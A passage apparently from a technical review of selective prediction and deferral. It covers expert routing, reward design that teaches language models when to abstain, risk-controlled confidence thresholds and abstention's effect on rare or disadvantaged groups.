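When only errors counted, MILD's routing looked much closer to the ideal, but its loss was lower by well under the standard deviation of 0.08. To reduce the loss, the router has to send each model the right questions as well as the right share of them.

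With fees, MILD's true improvement over TDEF is probably smaller than the reported one, because MILD's reported loss is lower than a perfect router could achieve. TDEF sent every question to the smallest model. A perfect router would reduce the loss from 1.1 to 1.0 on the 31.2% of questions that only the largest model answers correctly, and from 1.1 to 0.6 on the 12.0% where the middle model is best. This would lower the overall loss by 0.091, to 0.837. The standard deviation of 0.04 could explain why MILD's reported loss is below that.

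Other tests in the same setting give some support to the margins. The loss was 0.884 with equal margins, 0.822 with the theoretical ones and 0.813 with tuned ones. It was 0.942 with class-weighted cross-entropy and 0.915 with LDAM, the margin loss described earlier. Cortes and colleagues didn't test the simplest alternative, estimating each model's chance of being right, subtracting its fee and picking the model with the highest result. This rule needs no threshold, so it avoids their objection that confidence thresholds don't extend naturally to several experts. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether routing needs a special loss.

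### Scarce expert labels and changing experts

Most training sets don't record what an expert would have decided, and collecting those decisions can be expensive. Mozannar and Sontag tested a way to train with only some of them, using CIFAR10H, which contains about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They drew one of these labels at random for each image to simulate a typical annotator, who was right about 95.2% of the time. They trained on half of these images and on 50,000 others that had true labels but no human ones. They first trained a small model to predict when the annotator would be wrong and used it to fill in the missing expert decisions. They then trained with their loss on all the training images.

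| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Accuracy on answered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in expert data | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
| Training the classifier first, then deferral on the 5,000 | 96.0% | 60.8% | 98.1% |
| Separate models for classifier and expert | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

Separate training did no better than sending every image to the annotator. Filling in the expert data gained about one point over the annotator alone and saved about half of the work. If saving human time matters, the method in the middle row may be preferable, since it lost only 0.3 points and left fewer images to the annotator.

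The developer can also choose which expert decisions to collect. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) makes querying the experts part of the training procedure and limits the number of queries, whereas earlier work mostly assumed that the expert data were already available.

An expert's accuracy can also change as staff leave, reviewers get tired, or companies update their models. If the expert in the first example drops from 95% to 85% accuracy, the system should stop deferring on that input, but a system trained on the old decisions will keep deferring. With threshold correction, the developer can refit the estimate of $e$ on recent cases without retraining the classifier. These cases are a biased sample, though, because the expert sees only the inputs the system defers. Sending the expert a small random share of the other inputs would correct this.

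There is little evidence on how well deferral systems handle such changes. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* extends the theory from a fixed training set to online learning, but the experiments described above all used experts whose behaviour stayed the same. In the nearest test, Cortes and colleagues added 20% random noise to the estimated costs of the language models. TDEF's loss rose from 0.928 to 1.054, while MILD's rose only from 0.813 to 0.826. This is somewhat reassuring about poor estimates, but random noise doesn't imitate an expert who gets steadily worse, because that causes errors in one direction.

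### One stage or two

One-stage training is worth its risks when the classifier is small, data are limited, and a single expert is strong where the classifier is weak, so the classifier can leave those inputs to the expert. One-stage training also requires expert decisions, real or filled in, for most of the training data. If consulting the expert has a fee, the developer should train without the fee and apply it afterwards, or use a loss designed to avoid the smoothing.

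Two-stage training is the better default for large networks and for models that the developer can't retrain, such as a commercial language model. It works with several experts and with fees that change, and the developer can replace a failed router without changing the models. Its weakness is that the router can't correct the models' errors. If the classifier and the expert fail on the same inputs, the developer has to improve one of them or find a different expert.

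## Rewarding a language model for declining to answer

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The model therefore learns to decline only if declining scores higher than guessing, which never happens under the usual scoring.

### From a right-or-wrong score to a penalty for errors

A model usually scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If its answer has probability $p$ of being correct, guessing scores $p$ on average, so guessing beats abstaining even when $p$ is 1%. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers. They argue that both training and evaluation reward guessing, and that the remedy is to change how the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards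 are scored. Adding separate hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place.

A ternary reward gives the three outcomes separate values: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and $-\lambda$ for an error. Answering then earns

$$p-\lambda(1-p)$$

on average, which is positive when

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of $1/(1+\lambda)$.

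| Penalty $\lambda$ | Answer when $p$ exceeds | Equivalent abstention cost | Average score for answering at $p=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −3.0 |

Some researchers fix the penalty for errors at 1 and vary the reward $a$ for abstaining, which puts the threshold for answering at $(1+a)/2$. The reward only sets the incentive, and the model still has to learn which questions fall below the threshold.

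### What training without a penalty does to abstention

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all of which had answers. They tested the models on problems that were missing a key fact or contained a contradiction. After training, no model declined more than 2% of the unanswerable problems in the researchers' own test set. Refusal rates dropped for every model, in some cases by more than 80%.

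Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones reversed most of this. The model earned a point only for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable problem or for answering one of the others correctly. The table compares results from training with and without the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Declined, unanswerable maths | Declined, unanswerable factual questions | Correct, grade-school maths | Correct, AMC competition |
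|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The smallest model hardly learned to decline. The strong results on factual questions don't establish transfer, because the answerable test questions were all in mathematics, and a model that had learned to decline every factual question would score just as well.

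This reward also teaches the model to decline only when it suspects that a problem has no answer. If the problem has an answer that the model can't find, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong guess. Let $u$ be the probability that the problem has no answer, and $p$ the model's chance of solving it if it does have one. Declining earns $u$ on average, and answering earns $(1-u)p$. At $p=0.9$ the model should decline once $u$ exceeds 0.47, but at $p=0.1$ it should do so once $u$ exceeds 0.09. The model is therefore most likely to decline answerable problems when they are hard. The AMC scores fit this, but that test has only 40 problems, and scores on a harder set of Olympiad problems fell by just 1 or 2 points.

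Large models also lose the ability to abstain. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 data sets, including questions with unknown answers, missing details and false premises. Fine-tuning for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, and larger models were little better than smaller ones. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models have an internal representation of whether a problem is solvable but often fail to act on it, like the tool-calling models described earlier.

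Telling a model about a penalty for wrong answers doesn't make up for training it without one. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 100, a model that answers everything with a 10% error rate averages −9.1 points per question, while one that never answers gets 0. The models hardly changed their behaviour as the penalty rose from 1 to 100, though newer models may respond better.

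### How the update reinforces an abstention

Most studies of ternary rewards use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often eight. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The table shows three possible groups at a penalty of 3.

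| Group of eight | Mean reward | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Advantage of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 right, 3 wrong, 2 abstentions | −0.75 | 1.75 | −2.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | 0.25 | 0.75 | −3.25 | −0.25 |
| 6 right, 2 wrong | 0 | 1 | −3 | none to reinforce |

With three right answers out of six attempts, the model is below the threshold of 0.75 and the update favours abstaining, while five out of six puts it above the threshold and the update discourages abstaining. In the last group, the penalty only makes the step four times as large, without changing its direction. The advantages would be 0.25 and −0.75 without the penalty.

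A model that never abstains can't learn to do so from the penalty for wrong answers alone, because it produces no abstentions to reinforce. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) observed this with IBM's Granite-3.3-2B on open-ended mathematics problems. Before training, the model used the "I don't know" option on 0.03% of problems. At that rate, a group of eight sampled responses contains an abstention about once in every 400 problems. After training with a ternary reward, the model was right on 66% of the problems, wrong on 34%, and never abstained. A model that always abstains has a similar problem, because it produces no answers to reinforce.

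Abstentions also need their own reward, separate from those for right and wrong answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a group of two responses, one abstention and one wrong answer. If both count as failures, their rewards are equal, both advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. With rewards of 0 for the abstention and −1 for the wrong answer, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. In the paper's experiments, abstention quickly fell to almost nothing when it received the same reward as an error, but persisted under the ternary reward. Abstention became more common in groups where every attempt was wrong and less common in groups with at least one right answer.

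Standard GRPO also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of the penalty the developer chose. In a group of one answer and one abstention, the division makes the advantages 1 and −1 whatever the penalty $\lambda$ is. Training then favors abstaining whenever the answer is more likely wrong than right, so the threshold is 0.5 even if $\lambda$ is 9. Larger groups reduce this distortion, and leaving out the division removes it.

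### When the penalty exceeds what the model can bear

A high penalty can teach a model to decline everything. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, predict when this happens. Their analysis covers any reward that pays a fixed amount for one response without checking it. Suppose a model has to judge whether a program is correct. It can say "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a test can confirm, or it can say "correct", which no test can fully confirm. The reward is $b$ for "correct", true or not, and $r$ for a counterexample that works. On buggy programs, a GRPO step makes the honest verdict more probable when

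$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}>1+\kappa.$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the rate at which the model's counterexamples work, weighted towards programs on which it still gives both verdicts. The term $\kappa$ is the effect of training on correct programs, since as the model learns to call these "correct", it also calls buggy ones "correct" more often. This effect fades once the model has settled on the right verdict for the correct programs.

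With a ternary reward for abstention, "I don't know" is the response with the fixed payoff. Adding $\lambda$ to every reward changes none of the advantages and gives payoffs of $b=\lambda$ for abstaining, $r=1+\lambda$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. There is no second kind of question, so $\kappa=0$, and the condition for the model to keep answering becomes

$$\lambda<\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

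This is the earlier threshold, solved for $\lambda$. Chow's rule applies it to the chance of being right on each question, but Bottman and Oblomkov apply it to the model's average accuracy.

They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 100 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model was right on 70.1% of the training problems it attempted, so the critical penalty is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. Before training, it abstained on 2% of held-out problems.

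| Penalty | Relative to critical | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | one quarter | 0.37 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 times | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 times | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 times | 0.90 | 99% or more (two runs) |

In the run with a penalty of 2.93, the model kept answering although the penalty was above the critical value. The model was also improving at mathematics, and within 40 steps its accuracy on the training problems it attempted had passed 0.75. The paper's title calls this a "race" because the model stops answering unless its accuracy rises far enough while it still attempts many problems. At a penalty of 9.38, accuracy reached only 0.77 and 0.80 in the two runs, short of the 0.90 it needed, and the model stopped answering.

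A separate task gives better evidence that improvement determines the outcome. In logic problems with checkable proofs, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the ordinary reward with a random one, given at the model's initial success rate whether or not the proof was valid. Below the threshold, five of nine runs with the ordinary reward stayed honest and two were undecided, while all nine runs with the random reward collapsed. They did not test the random reward on abstention.

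#### A change of habit

At the highest penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Most of these were worth answering at any penalty in the table. Training had taught the model to stop answering without teaching it which answers to withhold.

The sizes of the updates suggest why. When the model is equally undecided about whether to answer two problems, the push towards answering each is proportional to $p(1+\lambda)-\lambda$, where $p$ is the model's accuracy on that problem. At $\lambda=9.38$, this is +1 for a problem the model always solves and −9.38 for one it never solves. At the average accuracy of 0.701, it is −2.1. If each update shifts the choice on all problems together, this negative average pushes the model towards abstaining on easy problems as well as hard ones. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't measure this shared movement for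 abstention, but in the logic task an update on one problem moved the verdict on the others almost equally. The model behaved as if it had a single bias, like the toy model that learned to act on every input.

At a penalty of 2.93, the model was slightly selective. It declined 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight before training, and 1% of the rest. But it still answered the other 89% of the harder group, even though its original success rate on each of those problems was at most 0.63, below the 0.75 needed to justify answering.

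A model that at first abstains on nearly every question can later become selective, if it still answers some of them. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. At a penalty of 10, abstention on the easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300, while abstention on the hard puzzles stayed above 95%. At a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything and never resumed answering.

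A developer can avoid much of this risk by measuring the model's accuracy first, starting with a penalty below $p/(1-p)$, and raising the penalty as accuracy improves. In one of the GSM8K runs at the lowest penalty, accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.79, which would raise the critical penalty to about 3.8. Bottman and Oblomkov tested such a schedule on the logic problems. Three runs that began with a more generous reward stayed at least 67% honest after the change to a harsher one, while runs that had the harsher reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. Nobody in these studies has tried such a schedule with abstention on real questions.

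### Four ways of setting the reward

| Study | Reward for right, abstaining, wrong | Models and questions | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 1, 0, −1 | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B; four sets of factual questions | Llama, no retrieval: errors 53.1% → 20.5%, correct 32.1% → 31.0% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | 1, 0, $-\lambda$, with $\lambda$ from 0 to 20 | Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles; Qwen3.5-4B on competition maths | Maths, $\lambda$ of 0 against 10: errors 11.4% → 2.75%, abstention near 0 → 34% |
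| Jha and colleagues | 1, $a$, −1, with $a$ from −0.5 to 0.3 for training without a warm-up | Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B on medical multiple choice; Granite on maths | Qwen, medical, $a=0.3$: errors 27.3% → 10.3%, correct 65.4% → 48.0% |
| Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR* | 1, 0, −1, with an adjusted advantage for abstaining | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B; AbstentionBench | Better than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 data sets |

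The accuracy of the answers a model does give is better evidence that it has learned when to abstain than a lower error rate across all questions. Abstaining at random would also lower the error rate, but it would leave the accuracy of the remaining answers unchanged.

By this measure, the abstentions that Wei and colleagues taught were selective. Without retrieved documents, Llama trained with the ternary reward answered about half of the questions and got 60% of those right. A version given the same reward for an abstention as for an error answered every question and got 37% right. The ternary reward reduced correct answers by 5.7 percentage points and errors by 43. On MuSiQue, however, which requires several steps of reasoning, Wei and colleagues' models gave more wrong answers than right ones, with or without retrieval. With a penalty of 1 per error, they would have scored higher by declining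 every question.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model at each penalty value, so their results show more clearly how many correct answers are lost when the penalty is high. On competition mathematics, the model trained at $\lambda=1$ got 87.6% of the problems right and 6.25% wrong. The model trained at $\lambda=10$ got about 63% right and 2.75% wrong, so it lost roughly 25 points of correct answers to avoid 3.5 points of errors. That trade is worthwhile only if an error is at least seven times as bad as a correct answer is good. A single model given the penalty in its prompt adjusted in the right direction, but too little to match the separately trained models.

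They also used each abstention as a signal to ask the same model again. Answers vary between attempts, and retrying raised accuracy on the logic puzzles from 77.5% to 92.5% for the model trained at $\lambda=1$.

Jha and colleagues' medical results offer a rough check on whether average accuracy determines the critical penalty. The table converts their rewards for abstaining into thresholds.

| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstention, Granite (47% accurate before training) | Abstention, Qwen (68% accurate) |
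|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

Granite largely stopped answering once the threshold passed its average accuracy. Qwen's accuracy stayed just above the highest threshold, and it kept answering most questions. As expected, neither model abstained in the first row, since a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Each test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in these figures are unreliable.

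To get Granite to abstain on open-ended mathematics, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on medical examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems, but only 57% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 66% for the model that never abstained. The two models had different rewards for abstaining and the margin of error is about ten points, so the fine-tuning may not have reduced accuracy. However, there is no sign that the abstentions were well chosen. When they instead placed the refusals on questions the model had got wrong, the results were worse. They attribute this to the number of refusals, which dominated the model's behaviour after fine-tuning.

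Pan and colleagues make the incentive to abstain depend on how hard each question is. If $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers among a group's attempts, they add $1-2\hat p$ to the advantage of every abstention. This term is 1 when all the attempts fail and $-1$ when all succeed. They add it after GRPO has normalized the rewards, because changing the reward itself would shift the group's mean and weaken the signal for rare correct answers.

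The adjustment is unlikely to change much in principle. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, an abstention already has a positive advantage when $\hat p$ is below 0.5 and a negative one when it is above. The added term always has the same sign as this advantage, so it makes the advantage larger in magnitude without moving the threshold. The evidence for a benefit is also weak. A method with no effect would score better on at least 17 of 31 data sets more than a third of the time, and each result comes from one training run on 656 questions. According to the abstract, the method has the best scores in five of six categories, but the results section lists only one such category for Llama and two for Qwen.

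### Training a separate judge of the answers

Wei and colleagues' main comparison does not include a calibrated confidence threshold on the original model as a baseline. Special losses for classifiers often failed to beat that baseline, and language models may not need special training either. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares special training with this baseline, using Qwen3-14B on short factual questions.

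One method gives a language model a reward of $1-\tau$ for a right answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right exceeds $\tau$. The model was trained to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and tested at 0.65 and 0.85. The prompt stated the threshold.

The alternatives leave the model unchanged and control whether its answer is shown. The simple filter prompts the model to judge whether its answer is correct, compares the scores the model gives to "True" and "False", and converts the difference into a probability with a formula fitted on 500 questions. The selector is a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, trained to judge answers using 8,000 candidate answers to 2,000 questions. The table averages the results over the two test thresholds.

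| System | Score, TriviaQA | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning versions | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Original model with calibrated filter | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Original model with trained selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
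| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions on average than the filter and made fewer errors, with all three random seeds. Refitting the filter's formula on the selector's 8,000 labels didn't help, so the gain came from learning new signs of error and not just from having more labels. Almost all of the added coverage came from the stricter threshold, 0.85, where the filter answered two of 2,000 questions and the selector answered 20.9%, with an error rate of 11.3%. At 0.65, both systems answered about 40% of the questions, but the selector's error rate was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for the filter.

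Reinforcement learning did much better than only telling the model the threshold, which agrees with the other studies. But Terven and colleagues mainly compared the four versions with one another. They varied the group size, whether the model practised each question at one threshold or three, and whether the penalty followed the threshold in the prompt. None of these changes gave a consistent gain. The differences changed sign across seeds, and all the confidence intervals included zero. One possible reason is that the threshold has no effect on the update when every response in a group is an answer.

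The reinforcement-learning results don't rule out a better training recipe. Those runs used 504 questions, compared with 2,000 for the selector, and TruthRL's training differed in its data, grading and settings. Still, the selector did better, and its three runs took 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs.

The selector didn't transfer well to NQ-Open, a second collection of factual questions. It ranked answers there better than the original confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.65. But its probabilities came from a formula fitted on TriviaQA and were too high. At a threshold of 0.65, answering scores higher than abstaining only if fewer than 35% of the answers are wrong. On NQ-Open, 45.7% were wrong, so the selector scored lower than a system that never answered would have.

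Part of this shortfall comes from the grading, which required an exact match with a reference answer. Human reviewers checked a sample and found that 40 of the 62 answers marked as errors were right. The sample overrepresents some kinds of case, so this share isn't an estimate for the whole test. Correcting the reviewed labels raised the selector's score on NQ-Open to −0.004, which isn't clearly different from zero. Strict grading during training can also teach a model to abstain too often, because it penalizes right answers.

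### Declining part-way through an answer

Reasoning models may write thousands of words before they reach a wrong answer. A selector that reads the finished answer can withhold it, but only after the model has used the computation to write it. A selector that reads only the question may not be able to predict where the reasoning will go wrong. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lets the system stop at any point in its reasoning.

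The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and $a$ for stopping without an answer. At each token, a small network uses the language model's internal activations to estimate the probability that the final answer will be correct. The system stops when this estimate drops below $a$. The network is trained on pieces of reasoning in which every position is labeled with whether the final answer was correct, while the language model stays unchanged.

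With accurate estimates, this rule never does worse on average than letting the model finish every answer, but it can do worse than waiting a few steps before deciding. Suppose $a$ is 0.20 and the estimate has dropped to 0.15, because there is a 10% chance that the next few steps will reveal a solution that is 95% likely to be right, and a correct answer is unlikely otherwise. Stopping now earns 0.20. Continuing for those few steps and stopping only if no solution appears earns $0.1\times0.95+0.9\times0.20$, or 0.275, on average. The reward doesn't account for the computation used by the extra tokens, so stopping early may still be better in practice.

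Davidov and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K and on OlympiadBench, which has much harder problems. The gains over other ways of abstaining were largest on OlympiadBench. Microsoft's Phi-3 solved 16% of those problems when it answered them all. When it abstained on 90%, it was right on 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for the baseline methods. Qwen2.5 solved 43% when it answered them all. When it abstained on 90%, it was right on 91% of the rest, compared with 75% for the baselines. Deciding from the question alone saves more computation, because the model writes nothing for the questions it declines. The dynamic rule kept 63% to 86% of those savings when it abstained on 10% of the questions, and 92% to 95% when it abstained on 90%.

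## Setting the threshold after training, and protecting rare classes

The developer must decide how high the confidence score has to be before the system answers, whether that score comes from a softmax, a selection head or a separate judge. They can set this threshold on held-out data without retraining. But a threshold that works on average can fail on a rare class, and it may stop working when the inputs change.

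### Choosing the threshold on held-out data

1. Set aside labelled cases that played no part in training, tuning or calibrating the model, with the mix of inputs expected in use.
2. Run the finished model on them and sort the cases by confidence. If weighting or resampling shifted the probabilities, correct them first.
3. Pick the threshold that fits the task. If abstaining has a set cost $c$, add up the cost of errors and abstentions at each candidate threshold and take the cheapest, which should be near $1-c$ if the scores are calibrated. For a fixed coverage, read the threshold off the ranking. For a cap on selective risk, use the procedure below.
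4. Count answers and errors separately for each class and group that matters.
5. Measure coverage and selective risk again on cases that step 3 didn't use.

Further fine-tuning changes the scores, so the developer has to repeat these steps after it.

A cap on selective risk is the hardest of the three to meet, because the error rate measured on held-out data depends partly on chance. If a selector accepts 500 cases and its true error rate is 3%, it will make 10 errors or fewer, and so appear to meet a 2% cap, more than one time in ten. Trying many thresholds and keeping the one that looks best makes this kind of false pass more likely.

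### How many cases a 2% guarantee needs

Geifman and El-Yaniv designed a procedure that allows for this. The developer chooses a cap on the error rate and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails. For any one threshold, suppose the selector accepts $n$ held-out cases and gets $d$ of them wrong. The procedure finds the error rate $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n}{j}b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

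The left side is the probability of making at most $d$ errors if the true error rate is $b$. At any higher rate, so few errors would be even less likely, so $b$ is an upper limit on the true error rate with confidence $1-\delta$.

The procedure finds a threshold by binary search, starting in the middle of the ranking. If the limit $b$ is under the cap, the procedure lowers the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise, it raises the threshold. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes about $\log_2 m$ steps for $m$ held-out cases. The limit could be wrong by chance at any step, so each step uses $\delta$ divided by the number of steps, which keeps the total chance of failure below $\delta$.

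With a cap of 2%, $\delta=0.001$ and 1,000 held-out cases, there are 10 steps, and each has to meet a probability of 0.0001. If the selector makes no errors at all, the equation becomes $(1-b)^n=0.0001$, and $b=0.02$ gives

$$n=\frac{\log 0.0001}{\log 0.98}\approx 456.$$

So even a selector that makes no errors needs 456 accepted cases, and a single error raises this to 583. A selector that is wrong 1% of the time, half the permitted rate, needs roughly 2,400 accepted cases, or about 4,000 labelled cases if it answers 60% of them.

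Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the procedure to ImageNet with about 25,000 held-out images and $\delta=0.001$. They counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five highest-scoring labels. With the error rate capped at 2%, the standard network ResNet-50 answered 59.35% of a separate test set and got 1.89% of its answers wrong. When only the top label counted, coverage fell to 25.9%.

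The test error stayed below the stated limit in all of their reported runs, but the limits look too tight. In the 59.35% result, the network accepted about 14,800 of the held-out images and got 1.81% of them wrong. By the formula, this supports a limit of about 2.3% at 99.9% confidence. A limit of 2.0% would hold with only about 95% confidence, even before allowing for the search.

Developers should also check the limit the procedure returns, because it can be well above the cap if the confidence score ranks inputs badly. The guarantee holds only while new inputs come from the same population as the held-out ones, and it applies to the average over all answers, not to each class separately.

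### What one threshold can hide

Suppose that 950 of 1,000 inputs belong to a common class and 50 to a rare one. With a single threshold, the system answers 90% of the common cases and 30% of the rare ones, or 855 common cases and 15 rare ones. Total coverage is high, at 87%, even though the system refuses 35 of the 50 rare cases.

Selective risk can also be low overall but high on rare cases. If 9 answers on common cases and 6 on rare cases are wrong, the overall error rate is 15/870, or 1.7%, which is under a 2% cap. But 6 of the 15 answers on rare cases are wrong, or 40%, and only 9 of the 50 rare cases get a correct answer.

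Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found such gaps on five data sets. In each data set, a misleading cue usually appears with a particular label, and networks learn to rely on it. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a network may rely on the tube to detect the fluid. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, whose condition may still be undiagnosed. The researchers grouped examples by each combination of label and cue, and tracked the group with the lowest accuracy as they raised the threshold.

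| Data | Task | Misleading cue | Worst group's accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond hair in photographs | gender | falls |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | rises and falls |
| CheXpert-device | fluid around the lung in X-rays | chest tube or other device | rises and falls |
| CivilComments | toxic comments | mention of Christianity | rises and falls |
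| MultiNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | negation words | rises slowly |

Abstention improved average accuracy on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, as average coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst group, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

The selectors also did substantially worse on the worst group than hypothetical ones that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chose them without regard to group. A different confidence score, based on how much the output varies when random units are switched off, gave similar results.

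### When abstaining makes a group's accuracy worse

Jones and colleagues explain these results through the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. For two labels, they measure confidence as half the log-odds of the predicted label. At a threshold $\tau$, the system abstains on every case with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F(t)$ is the share of a group's cases with a margin of at most $t$, the accuracy on answered cases is

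$$A(\tau)=\frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)+1-F(\tau)}.$$

They prove a rule for symmetric distributions in which the logarithm of $F$ is concave up to the mean, a condition that the normal distribution meets. Raising the threshold never lowers the group's accuracy if that accuracy is at least 50% when the model answers everything, and never improves it if it starts below 50%.

The table applies the formula to three groups whose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is $\tau=1$, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.88.

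| Mean margin | Accuracy, answering everything | Share answered at the threshold | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

The last group's bell curve is centred on the wrong side of zero, so more of its wrong answers than its right ones are far enough from zero to pass the threshold. This matches CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy started below 50%. The middle group's accuracy improves but still falls further behind the first group's.

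The rule doesn't cover every case. On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, accuracy in the worst groups started above 50%, rose, and then fell. The distributions for these groups had a long tail of confident errors.

The gaps grow from those that already exist when the model answers everything, so Jones and colleagues tried to close them in training. They used group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. The worst group's accuracy then improved as coverage fell, at about the rate of the imaginary group-blind selector, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but not when the model is in use.

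As a later remedy, Lee and colleagues (2021) train the classifier with an added constraint called "sufficiency". Casacuberta and Kanade (2025), in *Selective omniprediction and fair abstention*, instead start from a calibrated predictor whose errors average out within each listed group. They show how to turn it into a selector that abstains optimally within each of those groups, even if the groups overlap.

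### Abstaining for a low balanced error

Retraining isn't the only option when the neglected groups are sets of labels. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, change only the rule that turns a trained model's probabilities into decisions. Their goal is a low balanced error across these groups. With $K$ groups and $e_k$ as the error rate among the answered inputs of group $k$, they minimize

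$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e_k+c\,P(\text{abstain}).$$

Chow's rule is not optimal here, because the harm of an error depends on how many inputs from the same group the system answers. In the earlier example, one more error among the 855 answered common cases raises that group's error rate by about 0.1 percentage points, while one more among the 15 answered rare cases raises the rare group's rate by almost 7 points. The number of answered cases in each group depends on the selector, so fixed error penalties cannot replace these counts.

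To state the optimal rule, let $p_y$ be the probability of label $y$ and $k(y)$ its group. Let $\alpha_k$ be $K$ times the share of all inputs that belong to group $k$ and get an answer. The system should propose the label $\hat y$ with the highest $p_y/\alpha_{k(y)}$, and release it when

$$\sum_{y\neq\hat y}\frac{p_y}{\alpha_{k(y)}}-\sum_y \mu_{k(y)}\,p_y\le c.$$

The first sum is the expected penalty for errors, which is weighted more heavily in groups with few answered inputs. The second sum is a credit for answering. Differentiating the objective gives $\mu_k=e_k/\alpha_k$, so the credit is larger for a group with a high error rate, where each correct answer lowers the rate more.

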